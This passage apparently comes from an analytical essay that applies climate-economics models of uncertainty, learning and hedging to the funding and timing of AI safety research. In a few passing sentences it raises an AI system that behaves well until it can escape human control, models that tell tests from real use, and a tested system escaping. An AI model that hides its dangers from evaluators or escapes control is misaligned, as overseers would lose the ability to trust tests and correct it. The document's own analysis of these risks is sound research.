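Very unequal penalties can also pull the hedge toward one extreme. If a mistake of a given size costs 100 times as much in the severe world as in the mild one, the severe world's weight in the average must be multiplied by 100, which raises the rough $10.23 tax to about $28. As the penalty grows, the best tax approaches $100, however unlikely the severe world is. Blanford points out that a fixed limit on warming implies infinite damage above the threshold, so it has a similar effect. Yohe found that a tight limit on both the amount and the speed of warming seemed to call for unusually severe early cuts, although the same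 research community had found little reason for them when damage rose gradually.

### AI decisions that come in degrees and those that do not

Spending on AI safety research is close to the smooth case. A government can pay for ten researchers or a thousand, and if it chooses well, the first projects will be the most useful. In the invented example, someone who shares Irving's 50 percent would spend $49 billion, and someone as unconcerned as LeCun would spend nothing. A government that cannot tell which of them is right has good reason to spend an amount in between. There are exceptions. For example, if an experiment needs a minimum amount of computing power, half the money for it may buy nothing useful.

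Publishing a model's weights is all or nothing. If a company believes a model is 90 percent likely to be harmless, it cannot publish 90 percent of it and keep the rest as a hedge. But it can take smaller steps first, such as letting a few outside testers use the model on the company's computers and then opening it to paying customers. Those steps limit how many people can misuse the model while the company is still learning.

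The pause that Irving wants could be a case where a middle course is worse than either extreme. If one country stops while its rivals carry on, it bears the full burden of stopping and may get little protection in return. The benefit might arrive only once nearly every leading developer has joined. Moderate effort is then not a hedge, because a middle course makes sense only if losses rise steadily on both sides of the best choice. Even if a pause is all-or-nothing, there can still be room for cheaper preparation of the kind Lempert and Hammitt favored for the climate, such as developing ways to verify that companies have stopped.

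## Does the prospect of learning change what to do today? Webster's test

In the hedging models, the government always expected to learn the truth later. Manne and the other modelers could calculate how large its first step should be, but not whether expecting to learn had made that step smaller or larger. Testing the assumption that it makes the step smaller requires comparing this government with one that has the same beliefs, costs and options but will never learn the truth.

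Let *s*₁ be the early effort, *s*₂ the late effort and θ the unknown severity of the danger (*x*, *y* and *s* in the earlier formulas). A government that expects to learn θ before it chooses *s*₂ faces the act-then-learn problem:

min over *s*₁ of E[ min over *s*₂ of C(*s*₁, *s*₂, θ) ]

A government that will never learn θ has to pick a single *s*₂ for all cases:

min over *s*₁ and *s*₂ of E[ C(*s*₁, *s*₂, θ) ]

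The first government never has a higher expected cost than the second, because it can choose *s*₂ to suit the true value of θ. Webster asks whether its best *s*₁ also differs from the second government's. The learn-then-act benchmark is not used in this comparison, because both governments choose *s*₁ without knowing θ.

Webster points out that most earlier climate studies, including those of Manne and Richels and of Nordhaus and Popp, had answered other questions. Parson and Karwat warn that if a modeler introduces uncertainty by adding a small chance of catastrophe, the average damage also rises, and stricter early cuts may be a response to the worse average alone. The first studies of uncertainty and learning found that uncertainty favored stronger early cuts and that the prospect of learning partly offset this. Later studies found that either effect can go in either direction.

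### Epstein's theorem

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gave a general way to find which way the prospect of learning should shift today's decision. In one example, a planner can pave farmland for highways but cannot turn highways back into farmland. The more the planner will learn before the second round of building, the less land the planner should pave in the first. This extends the wild-land result to a planner who can pave any fraction of the land. In another example, a manufacturer can order machines early at a low price or later at a higher one, and the prospect of better information is a reason to order fewer early. In both examples, the prospect of learning favors a first step that leaves more room to adjust.

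In a third example, the answer depends on how easily workers can do the job of machines. A firm has to buy machines first and hire workers later, when it knows more about its product's price. If workers can easily replace machines, the prospect of better information leads the firm to buy fewer machines, because it can make up a shortfall by hiring. If they can't, the firm buys more machines, because it will want many workers if the price turns out high, and they will need equipment.

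Epstein's theorem covers all these cases. It concerns how the later benefit of slightly more early action depends on what the decision-maker will believe at the second date. Someone who now gives a danger even odds will still do so then if no news arrives, but will put the probability at either 0 or 1 if a definite answer arrives. The average belief is the same in both cases, but better information spreads the possible beliefs further apart. If a graph of the benefit against the belief is convex (curves upward), this spread raises the average benefit, and the prospect of learning justifies more early action. If the graph is concave (curves downward), the prospect of learning justifies less. If the graph is neither, the direction of the effect depends on the news expected, and Epstein states that some news would increase early action and some would reduce it.

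### Why the theorem did not settle climate policy

Climate policy falls into the undecided case. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions, so they had to derive a separate one. Economists who cited the land papers as proof that learning calls for stronger climate policy therefore claimed too much.

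Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) explain in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* that climate policy differs from most models of irreversible choices, in which today's decision affects the future only by removing options. Today's emissions do most of their harm by adding to the stock of gas in the atmosphere, which lowers later welfare directly. Options are limited in that society cannot emit a negative amount of gas later, but this matters only if the news is so bad that society would want to, which Gollier and colleagues consider unlikely.

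Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, examined how the two irreversibilities, lasting damage and wasted equipment, have opposite effects on what someone who expects to learn should do now. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, also published by Kolstad in 1996, suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it may leave more flexibility.

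Gollier and colleagues found that even people's attitude to risk can determine whether the prospect of learning raises or lowers consumption today. In their model, society consumes something that may turn out to be toxic, and the harm depends on the total consumed over two periods. Better information has two opposing effects. Society expects to manage the danger more efficiently, so it can worry less about the future and consume more now. But it will also respond more strongly to what it learns, which makes its future more variable, and a cautious society prepares for that by consuming less now.

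In a standard family of utility functions, the effect of learning depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Learning lowers early consumption if relative risk aversion is below 1 and raises it if above 1. At 1, which gives the logarithmic function common in climate models, learning has no effect. Gollier and colleagues suggest that this may be why Nordhaus, Manne and Richels, and others found so little effect. They also report that published estimates of relative risk aversion run from 0.1 to 100, so we can't tell from the data which case applies.

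The effect can be large. In a simulation with relative risk aversion of 0.5, moving from no information to fairly good information cut early consumption from 10 to 4. When the simulation also ruled out negative consumption in the second period, early consumption fell below 2.

### Webster's condition

Studies using climate models found that the prospect of learning barely changed abatement in the first step. The small effect was an increase in Nordhaus's 1994 results and a decrease in those of Ulph and Ulph. Both Kolstad and the Ulphs thought the effect was small because damage in their models was not severe enough for anyone to want to take back earlier emissions. Webster offers a different explanation.

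For learning to affect the first step, that step has to change the marginal cost or benefit of the second, meaning the cost or benefit of doing slightly more at the second date. If it does not, the total cost splits into two parts:

C(*s*₁, *s*₂, θ) = A(*s*₁, θ) + B(*s*₂, θ)

Then a government that expects to learn minimizes E[A(*s*₁, θ)] + E[ min over *s*₂ of B(*s*₂, θ) ]. A government that will never learn minimizes E[A(*s*₁, θ)] + min over *s*₂ of E[B(*s*₂, θ)]. Only the second term differs, and it does not contain *s*₁, so both governments choose the same first step. The condition for learning to be irrelevant to the first step is ∂²C/∂*s*₁∂*s*₂ = 0.

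Lasting harm alone is not enough for the prospect of learning to change today's decision. A ton of carbon dioxide emitted today may do damage for centuries, but all of that damage belongs in A. If today's ton does not change how much harm the next ton does, or how much it costs to avoid, then what people will know in ten years does not affect whether to emit today's ton.

The formula assumes that the first choice doesn't affect which second choices are available. That assumption fails for the wild-land planner, because building on the land rules out preserving it later. Removing a later option is an extreme form of interaction.

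An interaction makes an effect possible but does not guarantee it. In the logarithmic case of Gollier and colleagues, early consumption changes the marginal value of later consumption, yet learning has no effect. All-or-nothing choices can also hide an effect. In the first worked example, free news made waiting more attractive, but acting at once was still better with or without it.

### The test in MIT's climate model

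Webster next looked for an effect in the Integrated Global System Model, which MIT researchers built by linking a model of the world economy, divided into twelve regions, to a simplified climate model. Because the full model was too slow to run thousands of times, Webster used simpler formulas fitted to its results.

The industrialized countries make two decisions. The first sets how fast their emissions may grow from 2010 to 2019, from 0 percent a year to 1.4 percent, which amounts to no limit. The second sets the growth rate from 2020 to 2100, between −0.8 and 1.2 percent a year. Three things are uncertain: climate sensitivity (2.5°C or 4.5°C), how quickly the oceans take up heat and carbon, and how costly a given amount of warming is, with the high value eight times the low one. Each has an 80 percent chance of taking its mild value and a 20 percent chance of taking its severe one. The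 countries either learn all three values before the second decision or learn none of them.

Learning greatly changed the second decision. Compared with countries that never learned, those that did had an 80 percent chance of choosing higher emissions after 2020, a 14 percent chance of choosing lower ones and a 6 percent chance of choosing the same. The first decision was to impose no controls, with or without learning.

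The result at these reference values is weaker evidence than it seems. The countries cannot do less than impose no controls, so the first decision would have been the same even if the prospect of learning were a reason to do less. A small reason to do more could also have been too weak to justify the first cut. Webster's further tests are more informative because some of them made early controls worthwhile. When the chances of high climate sensitivity and slow ocean uptake were both 85 percent, the prospect of learning changed the first decision only if the chance of high damage was between 95 and 97.5 percent, and it then favored stricter controls. Experts consider such odds far too pessimistic. Webster also tried a first period of 40 years and discount rates from 0 to 10 percent, and the first decision was still almost always the same with or without learning.

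Webster attributes this to weak links between the periods in the model. Power plants built without limits on carbon make later cuts more expensive, for example, and a warmer ocean absorbs less carbon dioxide, but both effects are small. Damage rises almost linearly with the concentrations that near-term policies would produce. The model has no threshold at which ocean currents shift, and its early limits on emissions don't speed up the development of clean technology.

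To see what a strong link would do, Webster made the odds of expensive cuts after 2020 depend on how strict policy had been before, a crude way to represent innovation that a carbon price might set off. When the dependence was strong, the prospect of learning changed the first decision over wide ranges of the odds. It led the countries to cut more if high damage was moderately likely and less if high damage was very likely. If high damage was unlikely, it still made no difference.

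Webster explains the direction of the effect by comparing two regrets. Countries will regret having spent so much on early cuts if they learn that the damage is mild, and having done so little if they learn that it is severe. The prospect of learning weakens early action if the first regret is larger on average, and strengthens it if the second is. Webster expects the second to be larger when people think the damage is probably low but give a small probability to a disaster, since the bad news would then be the surprise.

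### Early safety work as a substitute or a complement

Two choices are **substitutes** if doing more of one lowers the value of doing more of the other, and **complements** if it raises that value. Webster uses the same distinction, but the accompanying algebraic example is wrong, because the first step described as the cheapest is the most expensive. The invented examples below apply the distinction to AI safety work and assume that danger and no danger are equally likely.

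Suppose first that early and late work do the same job. Complete protection takes a total effort of 1, and the harm depends on how far the total falls short. The government minimizes

*s*₁²/2 + *s*₂²/2 + θ(1 − *s*₁ − *s*₂)²/2

where θ is 4 if AI is dangerous and 0 if it is not. The first two terms are the costs of the work, which rise faster than the amount done. A government that will never learn θ uses its average, 2, and does 0.40 of the work at each date, leaving a gap of 0.20.

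Now suppose the government will learn whether AI is dangerous before it chooses its late effort. If it has done 0.40 early and AI proves dangerous, it will raise its late effort to 0.48, leaving a gap of only 0.12. The extra late work reduces the expected value of the last bit of early work from 0.40 to 0.24, but that bit still costs 0.40. The government does better to cut its early effort to 0.29. It then does 0.57 late if AI is dangerous and nothing if it is not.

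In the second example, early work prevents no harm by itself but makes late work more productive. The government minimizes

*s*₁²/2 + *s*₂²/2 − θ·*s*₂(1 + *s*₁/2)

where θ is 1 if AI is dangerous and 0 if it is not. The last term is the harm that late work prevents. A government that will never learn θ does 0.13 early and 0.53 late. One that expects to learn will do more than twice as much late work if the danger is real, so early work that makes it more productive is worth more. It raises its early effort to 0.29.

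A third government minimizes *s*₁²/2 + *s*₂²/2 − θ(*s*₁ + *s*₂), with θ again 0 or 1. Each unit of work prevents the same harm however much the government does at the other date. This satisfies Webster's condition for learning to be irrelevant, so the early effort is 0.50 whether or not the government learns θ before choosing *s*₂.

| How early and late work are related | Early effort if the government will never learn | Early effort if it expects to learn | Late effort if it never learns | Late effort after learning (no danger / danger) |
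|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 / 1.00 |
| Substitutes | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0 / 0.57 |
| Complements | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0 / 1.14 |

Epstein's theorem gives the same directions. Let *p* be the government's estimate of the probability of danger when it chooses its late effort. With substitutes, the benefit of extra early work is proportional to 4*p*/(1 + 4*p*), which flattens as *p* rises. This expression equals 2/3 at *p* = 1/2, while the average of its values at 0 and 1 is 2/5. With complements, the benefit is proportional to *p*², which gets steeper as *p* rises. Its value at *p* = 1/2 is 1/4, below the average of 1/2.

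Even when early and late work are substitutes, a government that expects to learn should still do some early work. The government in the example expects a complete, free and correct answer, and it still does more than two-thirds of the early work it would do if it didn't expect to learn. Expecting to learn is a reason to do less early work only if the government can do more late work when the news is bad. If there is only enough time for a late effort of 0.40, the early effort should be 0.40 whether or not the government expects to learn. If there is only enough time for 0.20, the early effort should be 0.53 in both cases.

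The rule for complements has exceptions as well. Suppose again that AI has an even chance of being dangerous. A late safety program would cost $10 billion and prevent $100 billion of harm if AI is dangerous, and $3 billion of early work would halve the program's cost. A government that will never learn whether AI is dangerous runs the program, so the early work saves $5 billion and is worth doing. A government that will learn first runs the program only half the time, so the early work saves $2.5 billion on average and is not worth doing. Learning weakens the case for early work here, even though early work makes late work cheaper, because a government that learns there is no danger cancels a program it would otherwise have run. A similar effect probably explains why Webster's countries cut less when they expected to learn and high damage was very likely.

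The prospect of learning can weaken early action even when the chance of disaster is small. If the probability of danger in the substitutes example is 10 percent instead of 50, the prospect of learning lowers early effort from 0.22 to 0.07. Webster expected it to strengthen early action in such cases, where bad news would be the surprise. But in this example late work can repair most of the damage from a slow start, so the regret over having done too little is small even though the danger is severe.

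### What this means for AI safety research

Research that solves a problem permanently probably substitutes for later research. If a team finds a reliable way to stop models from helping with cyberattacks, nobody will have to find it again. A funder who expects to learn soon whether the problem is serious therefore has some reason to hold back part of the money, provided researchers could still solve it in time.

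Other early work, such as training researchers, building test facilities and giving inspectors access to companies' computers, may prevent little harm this year but makes a later response more effective. The technical capacity that *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* proposes building is also a complement of later action, so expecting to learn more is usually a reason to pay for it now. Citing the same expectation as grounds for postponing all safety spending would be a mistake.

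A single project can both replace later work and help it. A study of how today's models deceive their users may settle some questions for good and also give later researchers better tools. It may also become obsolete when companies change how they build their systems, and then it neither replaces later work nor helps it. In that case, the prospect of learning doesn't affect whether to do the study, which depends on what it is worth in the meantime.

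Irving expects the answers to come too late, which in effect describes a government that never learns. In the examples, such a government should do more early work if that work replaces late work (0.40 instead of 0.29), but less if it makes late work more productive (0.13 instead of 0.29). Someone who doubts that the evidence will arrive in time should therefore prefer research that protects people directly over research that prepares for a well-informed response later.

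The probability of danger matters more to today's decision than the prospect of learning does. In the substitutes example, a government that expects to learn raises its early effort from 0.07 to 0.42 when the probability of danger rises from 10 to 90 percent, whereas the prospect of learning changes early effort by at most about 0.17 at any probability. Lange and Treich (2008), in *Uncertainty, learning and ambiguity in economic models on climate policy*, conclude that neither uncertainty nor learning is a general argument for raising or reducing emissions today. Webster thinks the two sides of the climate debate disagreed about the size of the damage and the costs, not about whether anyone would learn more. Similarly, Irving and LeCun would probably still disagree about early spending if both were certain that a definite answer would arrive in ten years.

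## When learning is slow, wrong or has to be produced: three climate studies

Before their second decision, the governments in the last section's examples learned either the whole truth or nothing. Real evidence usually arrives gradually and can be misleading, and some never appears unless somebody changes course to produce it. Climate researchers have modeled each of these complications, and each can change how much to do early.

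### Slow learning and fat tails

Kelly and Tan (2013), in *Learning and Climate Feedbacks*, studied a planner who does not know the climate sensitivity and revises an estimate of it every year as new temperature readings come in. In their model, next year's warming is

*T*next = *f* × *T* + 0.97 × log₂(*M*/*M*₀) + weather

where *T* is this year's warming since preindustrial times and *M*/*M*₀ is the amount of greenhouse gas in the air relative to the preindustrial amount. The weather adds a random shock of typically 0.11°C. The planner knows everything except *f*, the share of this year's warming that carries over into the next. Feedbacks such as melting ice make *f* larger. A doubling of greenhouse gases eventually warms the planet by 0.97/(1 − *f*) degrees.

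The planner's beliefs about *f* follow a normal distribution with mean 0.65 and standard deviation 0.13, but equal steps in *f* produce increasingly large steps in warming. Values of 0.52, 0.65, 0.78 and 0.91 imply sensitivities of about 2, 2.8, 4.4 and 11°C. This gives the distribution of sensitivities a **fat tail**, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. With an exponential tail, each extra degree would cut the chance of a higher sensitivity by the same proportion, so very high values would soon have negligible probability. In Kelly and Tan's distribution, doubling an already very high sensitivity only about halves the chance of exceeding it. The economist Martin Weitzman had shown that, under common assumptions, society would pay an unlimited amount to avoid such a risk. Kelly and Tan avoid this result by ruling out sensitivities above 26.8°C.

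Many economists expected it to take a long time to rule out a climate disaster, since disasters are rare. But a high sensitivity would also affect ordinary years. Starting from the 0.73°C of warming in 2005, a planet with a sensitivity of 4.26°C would on average be 0.09°C warmer the next year than one with a sensitivity of 2.76°C. That is almost as large as a typical weather shock, and the gap comes back every year. If *S* is the variance of the planner's beliefs about *f*, each reading changes it according to

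1/*S*new = 1/*S* + *T*²/0.11²

The first reading lowers the standard deviation from 0.13 to about 0.10. If that reading matches expectations, the chance of a sensitivity of 4.26°C or more falls from 16.5 percent to between 10 and 11 percent. The tail remains fat in the technical sense, but it contains less and less probability.

Kelly and Tan find that the planner needs, on average, about 9 years to be 99 percent sure that the sensitivity is not 1.5°C or more above the best estimate, and about 15 years to be 99.9 percent sure. Estimating the sensitivity to within 5 percent takes about 80 years. The table shows the results if the true value is 2.76°C.

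| Year | Chance of 4.26°C or more | 95 percent range | Emissions cut for insurance, with learning | Emissions cut for insurance, without learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16.5% | 0.97–7.09°C | 19% | 38% |
| 2010 | 1.3% | 2.07–3.57°C | 8% | 46% |
| 2015 | 0.02% | 2.39–3.30°C | 4% | 48% |
| 2020 | below 0.0001% | 2.51–3.19°C | 1% | 48% |

The last two columns show how far emissions are below those of a planner who knows the sensitivity. Expecting to learn halves the initial insurance and lowers the extra carbon tax from about $23 a ton to about $9. Webster found almost no such effect in the MIT model, but here later cuts can largely replace early ones, and the planner will soon know whether they are necessary. Even if the sensitivity turns out to be 5°C, the planner's emissions come within about 1 percent of the right level in 17 years.

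The model's first decade is now in the past, and real scientists did not learn nearly as fast. As Pindyck noted, their uncertainty about the sensitivity grew between 2007 and 2014. They faced more than one unknown, including how quickly the oceans absorb heat. When Kelly and Tan added an ocean layer to their simulations, the 9 and 15 years became 16 and 24. They call this only slightly longer, but it is an increase of roughly 70 percent. The halving of the insurance also depends on how much the planner cares about the future. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year instead of 5, learning reduces the initial insurance only from 47 to 36 percent. The model also leaves out tipping points, which Kelly and Tan expect would make the planner more cautious.

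A government worried about AI may likewise be able to rule out the worst possibilities long before it knows exactly how dangerous AI is. This works only if those possibilities have detectable effects in ordinary years. A system that behaved well until it was capable of escaping human control would have the same early record as a harmless one, so years of good behavior would provide little evidence about the danger that Irving fears.

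### When new evidence leads away from the truth

In 2008, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and Webster called it **negative learning** when new scientific information moves beliefs away from the truth, sometimes for years. This can happen when researchers interpret better data with an incomplete model. One of their examples is the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light.

In the 1970s, scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in aerosol sprays and refrigerators, were destroying ozone. Consumers boycotted the sprays, some firms switched to other chemicals before any law required it, and by 1976 production had dropped sharply. As chemists measured the relevant reactions more accurately and added some they had overlooked, their projections of ozone loss moved up and down. According to Physics Today's *The Antarctic ozone hole*, a National Academy of Sciences evaluation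 in 1982 suggested a loss of 5 to 9 percent over 100 years if CFC use kept growing at its 1977 rate. By 1984 the National Research Council's projection was only 2 to 4 percent, though it assumed that emissions would stay at their 1980 level. Nobody had yet observed a fall in total ozone. Many governments decided to wait and learn more, encouraged by industry opposition and fading public concern.

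In 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jon Shanklin reported that October ozone levels over Antarctica had dropped by about 30 percent. The losses were in the lower stratosphere, where, according to Physics Today, no study had predicted that extra chlorine would matter. The models described reactions between gases but generally left out reactions on particle surfaces, which chemists had assumed were too slow to be important. Better measurements of the gas reactions had made the projections more precise without correcting this mistake. Scientists who reviewed the models in the mid-1980s still thought it reasonable to hope that the models had become less likely to omit critical steps. Crutzen and Oppenheimer (2008), in *Learning about ozone depletion*, warn that science can mislead policymakers in this way when it combines limited observations with simplified models of a complex system.

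Part of the fall in the projections reflected lower emissions rather than mistakes, and scientists knew that renewed growth would raise the projected loss again. Governments also reacted quickly once they knew more, signing the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit CFCs, in 1987. Historians disagree about how much the ozone hole contributed to that treaty, but the hole strongly influenced the stricter agreements that followed.

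Oppenheimer, O'Neill and Webster also simulated negative learning about the climate. Their simulated scientists observe the climate from 2000 onward without knowing that an extra feedback sets in once warming passes 1°C. The feedback raises the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide by 40 percent. The scientists update their beliefs correctly, but they mistake the effect of the feedback for a higher climate sensitivity. If the true sensitivity is 3°C, they settle on a value that is too high but still predict too little future warming, because the effect of the feedback grows differently from that of a higher sensitivity. The 100-year forecasts they make in 2080 are worse than those they made in 2000.

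Governments that rely on these scientists cut emissions too little until they learn of the feedback in 2100, at an expected cost of $1.1 trillion. If the hidden feedback cools the planet instead, they cut too much, at an expected cost of about $10 billion. The cooling feedback has a somewhat weaker effect, 30 percent instead of 40, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap between the two costs.

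These losses are consistent with the rule that information never harms a single decision-maker, because the rule assumes that the decision-maker knows how reliable the information is. In the version of the first worked example where late safety work removes 45 percent of the harm, waiting costs $56 billion and acting now costs $60 billion. Suppose the news is a false all-clear in a share *q* of the cases where the danger is real, and the government trusts it. Waiting then costs $(56 + 44*q*) billion, which is more than acting now if *q* is above about 9 percent. If *q* is above about 20 percent, a government that has waited would do better to ignore the news and do the late work anyway, at a cost of $65 billion.

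AI developers could make the chemists' mistake with safety tests. A company may run more tests every year and grow more confident in the results, even though all of the tests share a flaw. One possible flaw is that models can increasingly tell a test from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report. Evidence can also mislead people into worrying or spending too much. In the mid-1970s, even the most conservative official outlooks for American nuclear power in 2000 were more than eight times too high, and anyone who built for that demand wasted money. Negative learning is therefore a reason to be humble about evidence, whichever way it points. Parson and Karwat advise drawing uncertainty bounds wider than seems necessary and considering what corroboration to require before new observations change a policy.

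### Cutting emissions to find out what causes warming

In *Optimal Learning on Climate Change*, the economists Sweder van Wijnbergen and Tim Willems answer skeptics who say that governments should not cut emissions until it is clear whether humans cause global warming. They reply that a cut would itself provide evidence. Warming should slow after the cut if humans are responsible and continue as before if they are not. A large enough increase in emissions would be just as informative, but nobody could take the extra gas out of the air afterwards.

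They cite acid rain as a precedent. In the 1960s, people disagreed about whether humans were making Norwegian lakes and streams acidic. Governments cut sulfur emissions drastically anyway, the acidity fell after several years, and little doubt remains about the cause.

In the model, a period lasts about 15 years, since weather hides any change in the trend for roughly that long. If emissions are *c*, the planet warms during the period by

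*bc* + noise, if humans are responsible

*a* + noise, if the cause is natural

where the noise is equally likely to take any value between −*e* and *e*. When *c* = *a*/*b*, both explanations predict the same warming and the data teach nothing. Van Wijnbergen and Willems assume that current emissions are at exactly this level, because otherwise the skeptics would have less reason to be unsure. The chance of learning the truth within one period rises as emissions move away from that level in either direction:

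*P* = |*a* − *bc*| / 2*e*, up to a maximum of 1

In the model, society has two periods left and one unit of fossil fuel. Emitting *c* in a period raises welfare by ln(*c*), and each unit of warming lowers it by 1. If humans are responsible for warming, each unit of emissions causes *b* units of it. A skeptic who gives human responsibility a probability *p* and ignores learning will emit 1/(*pb*) per period. One who expects some fixed chance of learning will emit less, saving fuel for the case where burning it proves harmless. From that lower level, a further cut raises the chance of learning and an increase lowers it. Van Wijnbergen and Willems conclude that skeptics should cut emissions, and that some should cut more than people who are sure humans are responsible.

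This argument shows only that a small further cut is more informative than a small increase. Since *P* rises in both directions, a large increase can still be better than any cut. The next table gives two cases where it is, with *p* = 0.5, *a* = 2 and *e* = 0.9. The gains are in the model's units of welfare, relative to leaving emissions unchanged.

| | *b* = 6 | *b* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Current emissions | 0.33 | 0.20 |
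| Best cut | to 0.19 | to 0.10 |
| Gain from the best cut | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Best increase | to 0.47 | to 0.38 |
| Gain from the best increase | 0.11 | 0.46 |

When *b* is 6, the model supports the paper's advice. When *b* is 10, the skeptic should nearly double emissions, even though each unit of emissions might do more harm. To be certain of learning the truth in that case, society must either cut emissions to 0.02 or raise them to 0.38. Before counting the value of the information, the cut lowers expected welfare by 1.40 and the increase lowers it by only 0.26. The cut does more damage because society would give up nine-tenths of its emissions. The better choice switches from a cut to an increase at a value of *b* between 7 and 8.

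The assumption that greenhouse gas cannot be removed also affects the model's results less than the paper suggests. Damage is proportional to total emissions, so if humans are responsible for warming, finding this out is worth the same however much they have already emitted. Higher emissions now reduce the value of the information only if warming is natural, because they leave less fuel to burn later.

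The advice may still be right for the actual climate. As in Pindyck's insurance argument, damage probably rises faster than temperature, and an increase in emissions could push the planet past a tipping point. Van Wijnbergen and Willems also point out that oceans cool more readily than they warm, so a cut might give a clear result sooner. But these reasons are specific to the climate, and applying the argument to another danger would require similar facts about it.

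The argument is also weaker for people who accept that humans cause warming and want to know how much. The 2012 version of *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* acknowledges that higher emissions make this easier to learn, but warns that the experiment is risky. Kelly and Tan find the same in their model, where a warmer planet gives a clearer signal, but the effect is small. With a much stricter policy, the probability that the planner still assigns to the tail in 2010 is 1.4 percent instead of 1.3 percent.

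### What someone who doubts the danger of AI should pay to learn

The closest AI counterpart to cutting emissions is slowing down development or use. For harms that people already blame on AI, this could help identify the cause, as it did for acid rain. If a government restricts a chatbot for a year and the harm falls, it has learned something about the cause. But a pause in building stronger systems would not reveal whether those systems are dangerous, because an unbuilt system causes no catastrophe whether or not it would have been dangerous.

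Adapting the climate model to AI shows the difference. Let *c* be the extra capability of the next AI system, which causes harm of *bc* + noise if AI is dangerous and only noise if it is not. The chance of learning the truth is then *bc*/2*e*. This chance is zero if nobody builds the system and rises with the system's capability, so a skeptic can no longer learn by experimenting in the safe direction.

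Capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, are a less risky way to learn. For example, evaluators can check whether a model can break into a computer network without giving it access to a real one. But they can only test systems that exist. Building a stronger system and studying it in isolation may be more informative, but the system could escape or be stolen.

The first worked example gives a rough idea of how much of that risk to accept. If late work again removes 30 percent of the harm, a skeptic who puts the probability of danger at 1 percent would wait, at an expected cost of $7.1 billion, and would pay up to $2 billion to find out immediately and for certain whether AI is dangerous. Suppose that building a stronger system would settle the question but, if AI is dangerous, would have a chance *r* of causing the full $1,000 billion of harm. Ignoring the system's cost and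 other benefits, the skeptic should build it if *r* is below about 41 percent, while someone who puts the probability of danger at 10 percent should do so only if *r* is below about 18 percent. Doubt about the danger therefore makes the risky experiment more attractive, whereas van Wijnbergen and Willems wanted to persuade doubters to choose the cautious one. The skeptic's limit depends heavily on the stakes, however, and would fall to about 2 percent if the possible harm were 100 times as large.

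A safe evaluation can be worth more to the skeptic than to someone more worried. Suppose it detects half of all real dangers and never raises a false alarm, and the original $1,000 billion is at stake. The skeptic would start safety work early only after a warning, so the evaluation is worth $1 billion to them. The person who initially puts the chance of danger at 10 percent would still put it at about 5.3 percent after a clean result. Early work is worthwhile above about 4.8 percent, so this person would do it whatever the evaluation found, and the evaluation is worth nothing to them.

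## When to do safety research if the arrival date of dangerous AI is unknown

In the worked examples so far, the government has known when it would get a second chance to act. People who plan AI safety research don't know when dangerous AI will arrive. If it is thirty years away, they may spend the next decade studying machines that nobody ends up building, but if it is three years away and they wait for clear warning signs, they may run out of time. In 2014 and 2015, two Oxford researchers, Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt, considered which kinds of work should come first under this uncertainty.

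### Work that gains from waiting and work that does not

Ord (2014) argues in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that the main reason to work late is nearsightedness. Distant threats are hard to see clearly, so people who start early often work on the wrong thing. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may find that a different danger mattered more, that mainstream AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that regulation would have done more good. Later researchers may also have better tools. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

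Other work is worth more the earlier it is done. If a field is training the wrong kind of specialist, each year before anyone notices adds to the waste, so Ord would put the choice of direction first. Lasting improvements in people's skills or an organization's efficiency should also come early, because that leaves more time to use them.

Early effort can also enlarge the field. Ord suggests that an hour spent recruiting people, who then recruit others, could well produce a hundred extra hours of work later, but this takes a long time. At a growth rate of 20 percent a year, one extra hour of work becomes about 95 hours after 25 years but only 2.5 hours after five. Very fast growth is also risky, since newcomers may change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

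Some research also has to be done in sequence, just as each floor of a skyscraper has to be built before the next, so hiring more people at the end cannot fully make up for a late start. Ord is least certain about this point and notes that examples from business suggest starting a couple of years ahead at most.

Ord therefore recommended choosing a direction and building the field first, then accumulating flexible resources such as money and influence, and leaving most specialist research until later. Some specialist research would still be needed early, to find out whether the danger was credible or to earn the subject academic respect. In the terms used earlier, most of the work Ord wanted done early complements later work.

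This order depended on having a lot of time. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate was a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and inferred that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. Twelve of those years have passed, and many forecasts have moved closer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power have central estimates in the 2030s, while some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI within one to four years. The median in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047. By Ord's reasoning, anyone who accepts the nearer dates should now do much more of the specialist research that he wanted to postpone.

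### Why an unlikely early arrival can deserve more work

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives a reason to do some safety research early even if dangerous AI is probably far off. An additional researcher makes a bigger difference if AI arrives soon, because only the few people already working on the problem can help, whereas many people will have had decades to work on it if AI arrives late. Someone who waits can still prepare for a late arrival but not for an early one.

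Cotton-Barratt assumes that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, even to within a factor of about a thousand. Doubling the total amount of work then raises the chance of success by about the same amount whether the total was small or large, so the benefit of one extra unit of work is proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is all the work that people will do before they need a solution. If early arrival would leave time for 1,000 researcher-years and late arrival for 10,000, an extra researcher-year is worth ten times as much in the early case.

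Cotton-Barratt compared making AI safe if it came within 20 years with making it safe if it came in the 50 years after that. Colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied the estimates for the comparison.

| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of arrival, soon to later | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work by the time of arrival, later to soon | 10 | 1.4–30 |
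| Work already done, later to soon | 3 | 1–10 |

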